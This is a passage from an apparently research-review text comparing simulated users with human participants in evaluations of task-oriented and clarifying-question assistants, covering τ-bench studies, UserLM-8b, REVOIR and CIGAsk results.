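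Corrections can distort the rate even more. Suppose a simulated customer notices every wrong cancellation, and undoing each one loses 2 points. Acting first is then better at any belief above 0.5, so the assistant again learns never to ask. But if half of real customers overlook the mistake and lose the full 20 points, a wrong cancellation loses 11 points on average, and the assistant should ask in 82% of conversations.

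### People and simulators on the same tasks

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) reports that few studies directly compare simulated users with human ones. Two studies from 2026 do so on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tests in which an agent uses software tools to change orders or flight bookings and a program checks the resulting database.

In the larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customer on 165 tasks, with three separate groups covering every task. Then 31 language models played the customer on the same tasks. The agent, which was always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

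The simulated customers wrote differently. The table compares people with GPT-4o, using word lists and text patterns to classify each message.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give more details at once. A person might write that they need help with a return under the name Sarah, while a simulator adds the surname, email address, order number and date. An assistant trained on such customers has less to ask about and may learn to ask too rarely. This is the opposite of the error in the table of asking rates, so we can't correct for a simulator just by making the assistant ask more or less.

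Zhou and colleagues combine behaviour, task success and satisfaction ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. In a small test on 50 tasks, a prompt based on the study's findings made some of GPT-5-mini's habits more human but lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6.

The reward was unreliable too. People judged that 70.6% of the conversations τ-bench scored as failures had succeeded, and that 33% of those it scored as successes had failed or only partly succeeded. Known faults in the tasks may explain some of this disagreement. When GPT-5.1 rated the conversations instead, it gave the agent higher scores than people did for human-likeness and for willingness to use it again. This is a reason to be cautious about rewards that include a language model's rating of the conversation, as CollabLLM's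 does.

The other study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), first kept GPT-4o as the agent on 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. This difference of nearly nine points is larger than many of the gains reported for training methods.

They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. The levels were based on how many times the agent had succeeded in five earlier runs with GPT-4o as the customer. On tasks where the agent had failed all five times, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded three times, it succeeded with only 39.0% of them.

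Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make hard tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. How they chose the tasks partly explains why the hard ones look too hard. Five failures in a row on a task are often partly due to chance, so the task's success rate would probably rise in new runs with the same simulator.

The success rate was also higher for White American customers who spoke Standard American English (50.6%) than for Black American customers who spoke African American Vernacular English (39.4%). The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. A single simulator can't represent both groups, and it predicted results less accurately for the Black customers.

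The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. The customer was the main source of the failure in 62.2% of the conversations with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. People misunderstood, were ambiguous or followed only part of their instructions. Their answers are therefore probably less reliable than a simulator's, which lowers the value of asking them questions.

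Participants in both studies got their intent from written instructions, just as a simulator gets it from a prompt, so the studies can't show how often real customers are undecided. Paid participants also have less reason to leave when a question annoys them. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users in coding and writing and found a large gap there too, so the problem isn't limited to customer service.

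### Language models trained to be users

Chat models may simulate users poorly because their training rewards them for being helpful. Naous and colleagues trained a model, UserLM-8b, to write the user's side of a conversation. They took about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o summarise in general terms what each user wanted. They then trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which had not been trained as an assistant, to predict each user message from the summary and the conversation so far. The model also learned to predict when the user would end the conversation.

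Two tests of user simulators measure faults that matter when an assistant asks questions. In the first, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A simulator should stay in the user's role and not supply one. GPT-4o did so in only 39% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 80% and UserLM-8b in 94%. The second test compared when simulators ended conversations with when real users had. On an accuracy score (F1) from 0 to 100, GPT-4o got 1.4, GPT-4o-mini 15.3 and UserLM-8b 63.5. Prompted chat models hardly ever ended the conversation, so they would seldom leave because an assistant in training asked too many questions.

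Naous and colleagues then used the simulators on 65 mathematics and coding tasks, with GPT-4o as the assistant. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They consider the lower figure more realistic. But UserLM-8b revealed only about three quarters of the required information, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and it often added demands that weren't in the original task. Some of the drop may come from conversations in which the assistant never received the information it needed.

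The results from τ-bench support this doubt. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on the index of similarity to people, below GPT-4o's 71.2, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. All four specialised user models in that study gave the agent a lower success rate than people did, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty in following the detailed instructions. A simulator that makes the assistant fail more often is therefore not necessarily more realistic. UserLM-8b seems closer to people in open conversation, where its training data came from, than when pursuing an assigned task.

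### Do the results about asking hold for a different user?

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with an inattentive user who brushed off each question with 20% probability, for example with "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's own user model didn't allow for this. Without corrections from the user, REVOIR still gave the most correct answers with two Llama models. When the user could correct answers, REVOIR with the smaller model scored within 0.004 of the information-gain variant on correctness and asked about half as many questions. The pattern held for the smaller model even when the user brushed off up to 90% of questions.

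REVOIR's advantage over information gain therefore doesn't depend on users answering every question. However, the test covers only the mildest fault in the table of asking rates, since a brush-off contains no false information.

A simulated user can give false answers even when it has been told the user's intent. CIGAsk replaced GPT-4o as the simulator with two smaller Qwen2.5 models and gave them the same intents. In a check of eight ambiguous cases, the 7-billion-parameter model answered in line with the intent every time, but the 3-billion-parameter model did so only once. When asked which expense the user meant, for example, it named research and development instead of selling and administrative costs.

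| Simulator | F1 | Asked, ambiguous questions | Asked, clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.3 | 85.6% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.7 | 46.2% | 13.0% |

With all three simulators, the assistant asked about ambiguous questions more often than clear ones. How often it asked depended on how reliable the answers were, as the theory predicts. It still asked about nearly half of the ambiguous questions with the unreliable simulator, probably because CIGAsk's bonus rewards asking regardless of the user's reply. The first two rows match closely, so a small, free model can replace GPT-4o here, but both models simulate cooperative users and were given the intent.

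Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also compared their simulator with people. Eight annotators from a university read finished conversations, along with what the user had meant, and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. Their verdict matched the simulator's in 72 of 89 cases, or 81%. But the annotators accepted 74 of the 89 answers, so a program that accepted every answer would have matched them slightly more often.

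The human annotators accepted 64 of the 71 answers that the simulator had accepted, but also 10 of the 18 it had rejected. Six of those 10 answers looked satisfactory but conflicted with the intended meaning, and the annotators missed the conflict even though they had been given that meaning. REVOIR asks fewer questions because it relies on users to correct its mistakes, and here the annotators overlooked mistakes that the simulator caught.

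The annotators also compared pairs of final answers and had a preference in 57 of 96 comparisons. The automatic correctness score matched their preference in 41 of those 57, more than the 28 or 29 expected by chance. But a score with this level of agreement is weak evidence when two methods differ by only one or two points out of 100.

### When trained assistants meet people

The annotators in these checks only read finished conversations and didn't answer the assistant's questions themselves, so we don't know whether people would answer as the simulators did. REVOIR and CIGAsk both list human responses as future work.

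Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM, an assistant trained with simulated users, on real people. It left them more satisfied and saved them time, so training with an imperfect simulator can still make an assistant more helpful to people. But satisfaction and time depend on the whole conversation, including the drafts and suggestions, so they don't show whether the assistant asked the right number of questions.

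We can't learn from any simulator how much people mind being asked questions. In the booking example, we chose the one-point penalty for each question, and the word limits in REVOIR and the penalties used by Berant and colleagues are also design choices. A simulated user can follow an instruction to be impatient, but the designer still has to decide how impatient.

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking stays the same. A travel site could test clarifying questions by giving customers two versions of its assistant that differ only in how readily they ask them. It could then count wrong cancellations, corrections and customers who leave after a question.
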